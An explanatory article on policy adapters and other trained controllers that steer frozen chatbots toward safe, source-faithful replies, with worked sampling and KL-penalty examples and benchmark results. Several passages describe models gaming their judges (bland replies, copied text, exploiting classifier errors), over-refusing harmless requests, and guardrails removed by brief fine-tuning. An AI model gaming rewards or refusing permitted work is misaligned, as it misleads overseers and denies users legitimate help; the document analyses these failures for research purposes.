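# Trained controllers that steer language-model dialogue toward safety and factual grounding

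## What is a dialogue controller, and why train one separately?

A dialogue controller is a small trained component that shapes the replies of a chatbot (the base model) without changing the chatbot's weights, the billions of numbers set during its training. Developers often train the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives scores and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Two common aims are to keep replies harmless and to keep them faithful to a source text given to the model, such as a manual or a patient leaflet.

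### How a model writes a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes in the conversation and its own unfinished reply, and computes a raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The program picks a token, appends it and starts again, so the probability of a whole text is a product of steps:

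P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The rule for picking each token matters a good deal. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared several rules on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. Searching for the most likely continuation produced text that looped, repeating one university's name over and over. Drawing at random from the full distribution produced gibberish, because the distribution's tail contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up often enough to derail a sentence.

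Two settings control the draw. Temperature, written t, divides every logit u before the softmax:

p(token) = exp(u/t) / Σ exp(u′/t)

Suppose a museum's assistant has written "Our doors open at", and only three tokens can come next: "nine" with a logit of 2, "ten" with 1 and "noon" with 0. At a temperature of t = 1, their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At t = 0.5 the distribution sharpens to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at t = 2 it flattens to 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. Low temperatures give cleaner text with less variety.

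In top-p sampling, the program keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, drops the rest and rescales. With p = 0.9 and t = 1, "nine" and "ten" together reach 91%, so the program drops "noon" and rescales the other two to 73.1% and 26.9%. The size of the set varies from step to step, from a single token where the model's distribution is peaked to as many as a thousand where it is flat.

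If the museum actually opens at ten, adjusting temperature or top-p won't fix the reply, because these settings never change how the tokens are ranked, and "nine" remains the most likely. Changing the ranking requires more information about what makes a reply good, which a controller learns in training.

### Policy, action, reward and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. A controller can also take other kinds of actions, such as inserting a sentence into the prompt. The reward is the number that training tries to raise. In dialogue, it often comes only once, at the end of the reply, from a judge, which is a model or classifier that scores replies. Training consists of sampling many replies,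 scoring them, making the actions in the better ones more probable, and repeating. The samples must vary enough to include good actions, and the problem of finding such actions is called exploration.

However, a judge measures something that only tends to accompany a good reply. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a family of Google dialogue models, cites a program called GenericBot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". It scores 70% on sensibleness, the share of replies that make sense in context, and beats some large dialogue models. Training on sensibleness alone would push a policy towards such replies. Similarly, a policy can satisfy a safety classifier by declining harmless requests (over-refusal), and a faithfulness judge may pass a reply that copies out a paragraph of the source without answering the question. If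 training pushes the score higher still, the output can stop reading as language, because the reward doesn't measure grammar.

The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the steered probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally the base model. With π for the steered policy and π_ref for the reference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence at one step is

KL = Σ π(x) × ln( π(x) / π_ref(x) )

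and training maximises the reward minus β × KL, where β sets how much drift costs. Say that training has moved the museum's assistant to 10% "nine", 85% "ten" and 5% "noon". Measured against the original probabilities at t = 1, the divergence is about 0.84. With β at 0.1 this one token costs 0.084, which is cheap if the correct hour lifts the reward from 0 to 1. Changing every ordinary word in the reply by as much would cost far more and earn nothing, so the penalty tends to confine the changes to places where they pay.

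### Safe, faithful and true

A safe reply does not cause or encourage harm, so judging safety requires written rules about which harms count. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote rules in three groups: content that risks harm, such as medical or financial advice or how-to instructions for violence; content that treats groups of people unjustly; and misinformation that could do damage. A reply passed if at least two of three crowdworkers cleared it on every rule. The researchers wrote the rules for American society and concede that other societies would need different ones.

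A reply is faithful if the source text supplied to the model supports everything the reply asserts. A reply can be faithful without being safe, and vice versa. For example, the museum's assistant might have an information sheet that lists a ten o'clock opening time and closure on Mondays. If a visitor asks about Monday morning and the assistant replies that Monday is a fine day to come and the doors open at nine, the reply is safe but contradicts the sheet twice. In another chat, a girl might paste in a blog post about a ten-day water fast, mention that she is fifteen and ask for a brief version of the plan. If the assistant summarises the post accurately, day by day, its reply is faithful but dangerous. A judge that checks only for safety would pass the museum reply, and one that checks only for faithfulness would pass the fasting summary.

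Truth about the world is a third property. If the museum changed its hours last week and nobody updated the sheet, the reply about Monday might be correct but would still be unfaithful to the sheet. The LaMDA paper measures groundedness, which lies between faithfulness and truth. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, it is the share whose claims authoritative sources can support. Those can be any reputable sources, whereas faithfulness is judged against one given text. The paper notes that groundedness does not guarantee accuracy, but it lets readers judge a reply by the reliability of its source.

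Faithfulness and knowledge are only loosely connected in benchmarks that test them separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes one test in which models must answer only from a supplied document and another in which they must answer factual questions from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory (76.4% against 63.2%) but lower on documents (69.0% against 74.2%). The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 30.7% from memory but 69.9% on documents. Gemini 3 Pro may have done worse on documents than its predecessor because a model with more facts in memory has more to add that the document lacks. Whatever the reason, developers cannot rely on making a model more knowledgeable to make its replies faithful.

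### Whether a bigger model would do

Making a model larger does not by itself make it safe and faithful, so controllers still have errors to correct. LaMDA is the classic evidence for this. It trained models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters (weights) on 1.56 trillion words, then compared them before and after fine-tuning, which is further training of a model's own weights on a smaller set of labelled examples. All scores are percentages.

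| Model | Sensibleness | Safety | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, no fine-tuning | 76.6 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| 8 billion, no fine-tuning | 79.1 | 87.5 | 47.1 |
| 137 billion, no fine-tuning | 80.2 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| 2 billion, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 93.8 | 53.0 |
| 137 billion, fine-tuned | 92.3 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

In the abstract, Thoppilan and colleagues write that scaling alone improves quality but brings "less improvements" on safety and factual grounding. The figures bear this out only partly. Safety rose 3.2 points over a nearly seventyfold increase in size. Groundedness, however, rose 12.9 points, more than any of the quality measures, and in the results section the authors drop it from the complaint and say only that scale does little for safety. What does hold for both is that scale left them well short of what crowdworkers achieved. The safety scores of the fine-tuned models are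 also telling: the smallest of them beat the largest model without fine-tuning by almost six points. (Part of that gain came from filtering candidate replies before one went out.)

These were raw models from 2022. Developers now routinely give dialogue models safety training before release, so a small and a large current model may differ in much besides size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the evidence risk by risk and reports that some properties improve with scale, some worsen and many stay flat, and that the direction often depends on how they are measured.

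Some studies have found newer or larger models to be safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found fewer violations in newer ones (a rank correlation of −0.61 with release date). Among 46 open-weight models, it also found fewer violations in larger ones, though that correlation was modest (−0.36). *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical conversations in Japanese, found larger models safer in all five model series it plotted.

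In other tests, larger or more capable models were sometimes less safe. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the share of unsafe replies from Google's Gemma 3 models was 6.2% at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models would open with a stern ethical disclaimer and then deliver the harmful content in full. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on human rights in everyday lives, includes some of the strongest recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on the harm score, where higher means safer. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable of the fifteen models and had the widest gap between capability and harm score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the strength of safeguards varies hugely with the provider, the type of request and whether the weights are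 open. A summary by the trade association techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, lists the finding that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards.

Size helps more consistently with factual support, but many errors remain. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations on law, research, medicine and coding, using deliberately hard questions and asking for citations. Hallucination, meaning claims or code without real support, fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 71.8% for the full GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Temperature made little difference. Web search, which gives the model source text, lowered Opus 4.5's rate to 30.2%. The remaining errors were largely failures of faithfulness to the source. On research questions, only 7.0% of Opus 4.5's claims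 with search had a faulty reference, but 29.5% had content that the cited source did not support. These models date from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

Even this trend has exceptions. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that on questions about things that do not exist, the open-weight Qwen 3 models generally improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, then got sharply worse at 32 billion. Llama 3 got worse in a similar way at 70 billion.

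LaMDA's finding therefore needs restating for current models. Scale often helps and sometimes hurts, and it has not yet made safety or factual grounding dependable. *David and Goliath* (Peng, 2026), a keynote at the dialogue conference SIGDial, makes the milder claim that scaling "does not fully solve" harmful output or hallucination. Peng develops steering methods and so has a stake in the claim, but the measurements support it.

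### Reasons to leave the base model alone

LaMDA improved mainly through fine-tuning, so a separate controller needs some other justification. One is that many providers sell the use of a model without releasing its weights, so customers can fine-tune it only in ways the provider offers. *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* (2023) describes a small adapter that needs the base model's output probabilities but not its parameters. If the provider withholds the probabilities too, customers can steer the model only through the prompt.

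Training a small controller also takes less computation than fine-tuning a large model. Fine-tuning the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA took 64 of Google's chips for 36 hours, while fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter version took 16 chips for 3 hours, one forty-eighth of the chip time. A controller of the smaller size would not save quite that much, because the large model usually has to run during the controller's training to produce replies for scoring, but the developer doesn't have to compute updates to the large model's weights.

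Optimising a language model for a reward can also damage its language. A controller can learn to exploit the same flaws in the judges that score it, but training it separately leaves the base model's weights unchanged and so preserves whatever fluency and safety training the model has. Fine-tuning can easily disturb that safety training. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites work in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to remove the guardrails of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

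Finally, an operator can remove or replace a controller. If it refuses too much, or one customer needs stricter behaviour than another, the operator can swap the small component and keep serving the same base model. An operator who fine-tunes the model instead can keep the old weights too, but then has to store and run two full copies. The drawback of a removable controller is that if the base model's weights are public, anyone can download them and run the model without it.

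### Where a controller can act

A controller can intervene at four points between a user's message and the finished reply:

- **Next-token probabilities:** it raises some tokens and lowers others before the program draws one, which is how a policy adapter, itself a small language model, does its work.
- **The prompt:** it rewrites or extends the text that the base model reads, in ordinary words.
- **Prefix tokens:** it places learned vectors in front of the input, which the base model processes like tokens although they correspond to no words.
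- **Internal activations:** it alters the numbers that pass between the base model's layers, for example by adding a steering vector, and for this the operator needs to run the model on hardware of their own or have equivalent access.

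## How does a policy adapter change a frozen model's word choices?

A policy adapter runs alongside the base model and shares its vocabulary. At every step, both models compute next-token probabilities for the same text, and the program multiplies the two probabilities for each token. The products no longer sum to 1, so it divides each of them by their total. *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)* gives the rule as

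p_combined(x) = p_base(x) × p_adapter(x) / Z

where x is a token and Z is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary. The program then draws the next token from p_combined with an ordinary sampling rule such as top-p.

Suppose a patient misses a dose and asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether to take a double dose. The reply can open with "Yes", "Maybe" or "Ask" (as in "Ask your pharmacist").

| Next token | Base | Adapter | Product | Combined |
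|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Maybe | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Ask | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The products sum to 0.26, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The adapter nearly doubles the probability of "Ask", but "Yes" is still the most likely opening. The base model gives "Yes" 6 times the probability of "Ask", and the adapter gives "Ask" 2.5 times the probability of "Yes", so "Yes" is still 2.4 times as likely when the two are combined. "Ask" overtakes "Yes" only if the adapter gives it more than 6 times the probability of "Yes". For instance, adapter probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 produce combined probabilities of 0.32, 0.32 and 0.37, which makes "Ask" the most likely opening. Adjusting temperature or top-p could not change the ranking in this way.

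An adapter can easily change the base model's word choice when the base model gives several tokens similar probabilities, but has difficulty when one token has nearly all the probability. If the adapter gives every token the same probability, it changes nothing. If either model gives a token a probability close to zero, the combined probability is usually close to zero too, so the base model can keep out ungrammatical words even when the adapter would write poorly on its own.

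Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding logits, and some researchers describe the method that way. *Universal Reasoner* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2025) improves a frozen model's mathematics by adding the logits of a small trained module to the model's own. It is the recent method most similar to IPA, and the paper includes a control that helps in interpreting the older results. An adapter normally starts out as an ordinary pretrained language model, so it changes the base model's choices even before training. If it were an exact copy of the base model, the product would square every probability, and after normalization 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Setting the temperature to 0.5 has the same effect. Some of an adapter's benefit might therefore come from sharper sampling rather than from the reward.

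Kim and colleagues tested this by adding an untrained module. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 24.7 alone on five mathematics benchmarks, 25.5 with an untrained 1-billion-parameter module and 33.3 with a trained one. The three averages for a Qwen model were 33.7, 35.2 and 42.7. Most of the gain in these tests came from training.

The method has some practical limits. The IPA paper names GPT-4 as a model that it could not steer, because OpenAI released only the text and not the output probabilities. Both models also have to run for every token. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, a sentence took 0.08 seconds with the adapter and 0.03 seconds without it. The adapter can be very small, however. One made from a compressed version of GPT-2 reduced toxic text from GPT-3, a model roughly a thousand times larger, about as well as bigger adapters did. (In another experiment the researchers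 steered LLaMA-13B with an adapter built from LLaMA-7B, which is more than half its size.)

### Training only the adapter

Training repeats four steps:

1. The program draws replies to a set of training prompts from the combined model.
2. A judge scores each finished reply.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the adapter's weights so that the combined model becomes more likely to produce the high-scoring replies. The base model's weights stay as they are.
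4. The program draws new replies with the updated adapter.

The replies used in training have to come from the combined model (the frozen model plus the adapter) because users see only its output. An adapter trained on its own replies would learn to write good text by itself, but its purpose is to correct the frozen model's text.

The third step needs the base model's probabilities but no calculation back through its layers. Suppose the program drew "Ask", the reply went on to send the patient to a pharmacist, and the judge scored it above average. To make "Ask" more likely, the simplest algorithm raises the adapter's logit for that token in proportion to 1 minus the token's combined probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own token's combined probability. The changes are +0.81 for "Ask", −0.46 for "Yes" and −0.35 for "Maybe", each multiplied by a step size. With an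 exaggerated step size of 1, the adapter's probabilities become 0.09 for "Yes", 0.15 for "Maybe" and 0.77 for "Ask", and the combined probabilities become 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. If the reply had scored below average, the logits would have moved in the opposite direction.

Because the score comes only at the end of the reply, this algorithm gives every token in the reply the same credit. Over many replies, tokens that don't affect the score appear in both good and bad replies, so the changes to their probabilities roughly cancel, while the changes for tokens that do affect it accumulate. This is one reason training takes so many samples.

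The choice of score matters as much here as in any reinforcement learning. In one IPA experiment, GPT-3 had to write a sentence containing given keywords in a given order. An adapter rewarded only for the keywords got them right in 90.75% of sentences but scored 83.91 on fluency. When the researchers multiplied the keyword score by a fluency score, the adapter got 88.54% right and scored 92.58 on fluency. Multiplying works well because an output that fails on either score gets almost no reward.

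### Quark and PPO

IPA does not depend on a particular reinforcement-learning algorithm, but most of its experiments use *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which was designed to fine-tune whole models, mainly to stop them producing toxic or repetitive text. Quark makes reinforcement learning similar to ordinary language-model training, in which a model learns to predict example texts.

Quark keeps a growing pool of replies with their scores. It sorts the pool by score and cuts it into equal bins, usually five in the toxicity experiments. With ten replies in the pool, the worst two would go into bin 1 and the best two into bin 5. Each bin has its own label, a new token added to the vocabulary. Quark puts the label of a reply's bin in front of the prompt and trains the model to predict the reply. After enough examples, the model produces a different kind of reply for each label. To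 collect new samples, Quark puts the best bin's label in front of every prompt, adds the resulting replies to the pool and sorts again. As better replies come in, the standard for the best bin rises. Users always get replies written with the best bin's label.

During training, Quark maximises

ln p(reply | prompt, label) − β × KL

with the KL term summed over the tokens of the reply. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one defined earlier: it averages over the original model's probabilities instead of the new model's. The penalty is therefore heaviest when the new model almost stops using words that the original would use.

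Bad replies seem to be useful in training because their labels allow the model to tell them from good ones. When Lu and colleagues trained on only the best bin, 1.4% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25, compared with 3.5% when they used all the bins. But the text was worse. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another language model, rose from 12.72 to 21.92, and the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of high-scoring texts. When they trained on good samples without any labels, 14.6% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation.

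PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, learns from the scores more directly. It draws a batch of replies from the current policy and compares each reply's score with a baseline, usually the score predicted by a second trained model. PPO makes a reply's tokens more likely if its score beats the baseline and less likely if it doesn't. It then discards the batch and draws another, whereas Quark keeps old replies in its pool.

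PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. It divides each token's new probability by its old one. Once this ratio is more than a set amount above 1 for a good reply, or below 1 for a bad one, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. If the limit is 0.2, a good reply can raise "Ask" from 19% to about 23%, compared with 45% in the exaggerated step above. Raising it further requires fresh samples. PPO applies the KL penalty by subtracting β × ln(p_new / p_original) from the reward for the sampled reply, which gives a noisy estimate of the divergence. Quark instead computes the exact divergence over the vocabulary at each step.

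Lu and colleagues argue that Quark is easier to run because it needs neither a second trained model nor a limit on each step. GRPO, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues use, also needs no second model, but it keeps PPO's limit. It draws several replies to the same prompt, then subtracts the mean score from each reply's score and divides by the standard deviation.

When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2 Large, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 52.0% to 4.4% with PPO and 3.5% with Quark, and Quark's text was also more predictable. For adapters on the same base model, the results differed even less between algorithms, with toxic shares of 3.1% for Quark, 2.9% for PPO and 3.2% for NLPO, a variant of PPO. These differences are too small to rank the algorithms. Perspective API, a Google service that rates how toxic a text is, supplied both the reward and the final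 scores, so some of the improvement could come from exploiting errors in its ratings.

### The best possible policy under a KL penalty

Whatever the algorithm, it helps to know what perfect training would produce. Training seeks the policy π that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty. For whole replies y with reward r(y), that quantity is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

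Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why this has an exact solution, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. The reward r(y) equals β × ln exp(r(y)/β), so both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Call its sum Z and define

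π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing the square brackets by Z × π*(y) gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The term β ln Z does not depend on π, so J is highest when the KL divergence is smallest. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. This policy is the reference model's distribution multiplied by an exponential of the reward and rescaled.

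After "Our doors open at", the museum assistant's probabilities were 66.5% for "nine", 24.5% for "ten" and 9.0% for "noon". Suppose the reply ends after the next token, and the correct answer, "ten", earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The optimum adds 1/β to the logit of "ten". With β at 1, "nine" and "ten" tie at 46.8% each. With β at 0.5, "ten" rises to 70.5%, and with β at 0.1 it exceeds 99.9%. The ratio of "nine" to "noon" stays the same because the judge scored them equally.

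If β falls to zero, the penalty disappears and all the probability goes to the highest-scoring reply. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that a better judge or more thorough exploration would not prevent it. A policy that maximises reward alone will give the same reply to a prompt every time, even if that reply really is the best. With the penalty, many good replies remain possible, each in proportion to how likely the base model was to write it.

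"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" reads the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief about what to write and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, a stronger claim than a user of adapters needs. But the Bayesian view does distinguish two ways a controller can fail. The target π* can be wrong because the judge scores the wrong thing, or the trained controller can fall short of a correct target. More training helps only with the second problem.

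Quark's target distribution is slightly different. By Bayes' rule, putting the best bin's label in front of the prompt multiplies each reply's probability by its chance of landing in that bin. This also raises the probability of high-scoring replies in proportion to how likely they already were, but the multiplier depends on a reply's rank in the pool rather than on an exponential of its reward.

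### From whole replies to single tokens

An adapter has to act before the reply is finished, when there is nothing to score yet. The optimum for whole replies implies an optimum for each token. To find the probability that π* continues with a particular token, add up π*(y) over every reply that begins with the text so far plus that token. The probability of the text so far is the same for every candidate and cancels, leaving

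π*(token) = π_ref(token) × M(token) / Z

where M(token) is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the reply after that token, and Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the assistant is starting its reply about opening hours, and its base model is equally likely to begin with "We" or "Please". After "We", half of the base model's continuations give the right hour and score 1, and the other half give the wrong hour and score 0. After "Please", it always asks the visitor to check the website, which the judge scores at 0.6. "Please" therefore has the higher average score. However, with β at 0.1, M is about 11,000 for "We" and about 400 for "Please", so the optimum begins with "We" 96% of the time. The riskier opening is better here because the optimum also steers the next few tokens towards the right hour. With β at 10, that steering is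 too weak to rely on, and the optimum is slightly more likely to begin with "Please".

Kim and colleagues write the same formula in logarithms and call β × ln M the soft Q-function, the best future reward obtainable after a token, after subtracting the KL penalty. Computing it exactly requires generating every possible continuation, which is impossible for real replies. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead use an exponential of the plain average reward, which a separate value function can learn to predict. This rule would favour "Please" at every setting, since 0.6 exceeds 0.5. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their token-by-token formulation is more restrictive than optimising whole replies.

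A policy adapter learns the multipliers without estimating them explicitly. The formula for π*(token) is the formula for the combined model with M(token) in place of the adapter's probability. The multipliers don't sum to 1, but dividing each by their total makes them a probability distribution, and normalizing by Z cancels the effect of that division. So for any reward and any β, some set of adapter probabilities would make the combined model optimal. In the pharmacy example, probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 are optimal if the multipliers for "Yes", "Maybe" and "Ask" are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 5. With β at 1, this means that "Maybe" is worth 0.41 more future reward than "Yes", and "Ask" is worth 0.92 more than "Yes".

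Kim and colleagues prove that if training brings the combined model to the optimum, the adapter's log-probabilities equal the soft Q-function divided by β. However, a small network may not be able to represent the right multipliers for every conversation, and training may not find them even if it can. Kim and colleagues say that checking the equality directly is intractable, so they tested a consequence of it on a set of school mathematics problems. The adapter gave higher total log-probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones, and the gap widened with training. This matches the theory's prediction, but many imperfect adapters would also pass the test.

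Their training setup also departs from the formula by using a KL penalty that measures distance from the base model combined with the untrained module, rather than from the base model alone. The best policy under that penalty therefore keeps any sharpening the untrained module introduced.

Because log-probabilities add, an operator can in principle use several adapters at once, for example one for safety and one for faithfulness, and adjust the weight of each. Kim and colleagues present this as the optimum for a weighted sum of the rewards. This is true for whole replies but only approximately true token by token, because the average of exp(r/β) for two rewards together generally differs from the product of their separate averages. Their results with hospital records are mixed. A module trained to predict readmission raised accuracy on that task from 39.5% to 52.9%, but adding a second module,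 trained to predict length of stay, lowered it to 44.9%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose slightly with both. Developers who combine a safety adapter and a faithfulness adapter should therefore test them together.

### A smaller stand-in for the base model

Running a model the size of GPT-3 for every training reply is too expensive, so IPA replaces it during training with a smaller model that behaves similarly, called an approximate policy. After training, it attaches the adapter to the base model.

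As a stand-in, they either used an existing smaller model, such as GPT-2 in place of GPT-3, or distilled one by collecting GPT-3's replies to the task's prompts and fine-tuning GPT-2 to imitate them. In the keyword task, collecting the replies cost $28.59, while fine-tuning GPT-3 itself cost $156.82.

The formulas suggest why this can work. For whole replies, the optimum multiplies the base model's probabilities by exp(r/β), a factor that depends on the reply and the judge but not on the base model. An adapter that captured this factor perfectly would suit any base model. For single tokens, the multiplier is an average over the continuations the base model would generate, so the stand-in only has to resemble the real model in the rewards its continuations receive after the same opening. This resemblance matters most early in a reply, because by the last token no continuation remains and the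 multiplier is exp(r/β) for every model.

The toxicity experiments compared both kinds of stand-in, with an early instruction-following version of GPT-3 as the real base model:

| GPT-3 with | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| no adapter | 19.7% | 10.65 |
| adapter trained on ordinary GPT-2 | 5.6% | 10.34 |
| adapter trained on distilled GPT-3 | 2.8% | 12.68 |

Even the adapter trained on the ordinary GPT-2 stand-in removed most of the toxic continuations. The adapter trained on the distilled stand-in halved the number that remained, but perplexity rose somewhat. Human raters who compared pairs of texts saw smaller differences, and in most pairs they saw none. They judged text from the GPT-2-trained adapter less toxic than plain GPT-3's in 17% of comparisons and more toxic in 9%. For the distilled version, the figures were 18% and 5%.

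The most obvious risk is that the stand-in model cannot do the task. Ordinary GPT-2 could not write sentences with the keywords in order, so training with it would have produced few good samples to reinforce. The researchers therefore used a distilled stand-in for that task, and the adapter raised GPT-3's success rate from 37% to 89%.

A stand-in may also make different mistakes from the real base model. The stronger pharmacy adapter, with probabilities of 0.1 for "Yes", 0.2 for "Maybe" and 0.7 for "Ask", was trained beside a stand-in that opens with "Yes" 60% of the time. If the real model is already cautious and gives "Yes" 10%, "Maybe" 30% and "Ask" 60%, the adapter raises "Ask" to 86%. Across many questions, this extra caution would become over-refusal. If the real model instead gives "Yes" 95%, "Maybe" 4% and "Ask" 1%, the same adapter leaves "Yes" at 86%. The KL penalty does not prevent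 either error, because during training it compares the combined model with the stand-in or a similar reference, not the real base model. Distillation reduces the mismatch, but only for prompts like those used to collect the replies.

More recent work on reasoning, rather than dialogue, supports the idea that small models' adjustments carry over to larger ones. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter module with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, then attached it to a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.1 to 53.6. This 2.5-point gain is much smaller than the 9.0 points the module added to the smaller model, perhaps partly because the larger model had less room to improve.

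*RAST* (2025) and *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) describe a method that takes the logits of a small model already trained to reason, subtracts the logits of the same model before that training, and adds the difference to a large model's logits. This requires no adapter trained for the combination. The subtraction removes the general knowledge of language that the small and large models share, which an adapter built from a pretrained model counts twice. In the logit-arithmetic experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved the results of a frozen 32-billion-parameter model by a relative 21.5%.

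In IPA's dialogue experiments, the stand-in was much closer in size to the model it replaced. A 1-billion-parameter version of Blenderbot, a family of open dialogue models, replaced a 3-billion-parameter version during training.

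## How much did policy adapters improve safety and faithfulness in dialogue?

The main evidence comes from two 2023 experiments in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*. In one, an adapter raised the average safety score of a chatbot's replies from 0.53 to 0.78 on a scale of 0 to 1, though human raters saw a smaller improvement. In the other, an adapter raised the faithfulness score from 10.3 to 76.6 out of 100. No human raters evaluated that adapter's replies, which shared most of their words with the source.

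Both experiments steered the 3-billion-parameter version of Blenderbot, using an adapter that started as the 1-billion-parameter version. The researchers trained the adapter with Quark, for 15,000 steps on safety and 12,500 on faithfulness, and set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.1. The reward was the product of three scores. One measured safety or faithfulness, and the other two, coherence and engagingness, came from UniEval, a model that rates generated text.

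### What counts as unsafe in DiaSafety

The safety experiment used DiaSafety, a dataset that Sun, Xu and colleagues presented in *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021). Its unsafe replies look harmless in isolation and become unsafe only as answers to a particular message. For example, "I think so" is harmless unless it answers a racist claim. The dataset covers five kinds of unsafe reply:

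- **Offending the user:** the chatbot mocks or insults the user, for instance by answering "You are totally a troll" with "Aren't you?"
- **Risk ignorance:** it overlooks or worsens a danger to the user's health, such as by agreeing that suicide is a good option.
- **Unauthorized expertise:** a general-purpose chatbot gives medical advice.
- **Toxicity agreement:** it endorses a hateful or violent message.
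- **Biased opinion:** it expresses prejudice about gender, race or religion.

Sun and colleagues also define a sixth kind, giving opinions on sensitive topics, but they collected no examples of it because people disagree so much about which topics are sensitive.

Most of the conversations come from Reddit. The rest come from existing datasets, such as one of medical consultations, and from replies that chatbots (including Blenderbot) generated to provocative messages. Three crowdworkers judged each reply for offence, risk ignorance and bias, and the majority judgement became the label. Classifiers labelled the other two categories, and human checks found at least 92% of those labels correct. The dataset contains 6,311 safe and 5,181 unsafe replies. (The IPA paper reports 54,000 unsafe examples, which doesn't match.) The crowdworkers often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 0.37 on a scale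 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was only 0.24 for risk ignorance.

A classifier needs both the message and the reply to do well on this data. Sun and colleagues trained one that reached an F1 score of 85.7% at separating safe from unsafe replies. Perspective API scored 58.3%, not much better than random guessing at 50.8%. When the classifier also had to identify the category, its F1 score was 84.0% with both the message and the reply, but 70.6% with only the reply.

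Medical advice was an exception, with an F1 score of 90.9% even without the message, probably because medical terms and suggestions are easy to spot. A controller trained with such a classifier can score well by avoiding all medical topics, including harmless ones. The IPA researchers trained their own classifier on DiaSafety but do not report its accuracy, so the figures from Sun and colleagues are the best available guide to how reliable the reward was.

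### Safer replies, by two measures

The IPA researchers compared the steered Blenderbot with the unsteered one, two other open dialogue models and an early version of ChatGPT. Their classifier scored the replies, and crowdworkers rated 200 examples for safety and coherence on three-point scales.

| Model | Safety (classifier) | Safety (human) | Coherence (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blenderbot | 0.53 | 1.43 | 2.60 |
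| Blenderbot with adapter | 0.78 | 1.57 | 2.75 |
| ChatGPT | 0.74 | 1.60 | 2.68 |
| GODEL | 0.49 | 1.40 | 2.53 |
| DialoGPT | 0.46 | 1.34 | 2.45 |

The classifier that produced the first column also supplied the reward, so some of the rise from 0.53 to 0.78 may come from replies that the classifier wrongly scores highly. The comparison with ChatGPT favours the adapter because ChatGPT was not trained against this classifier.

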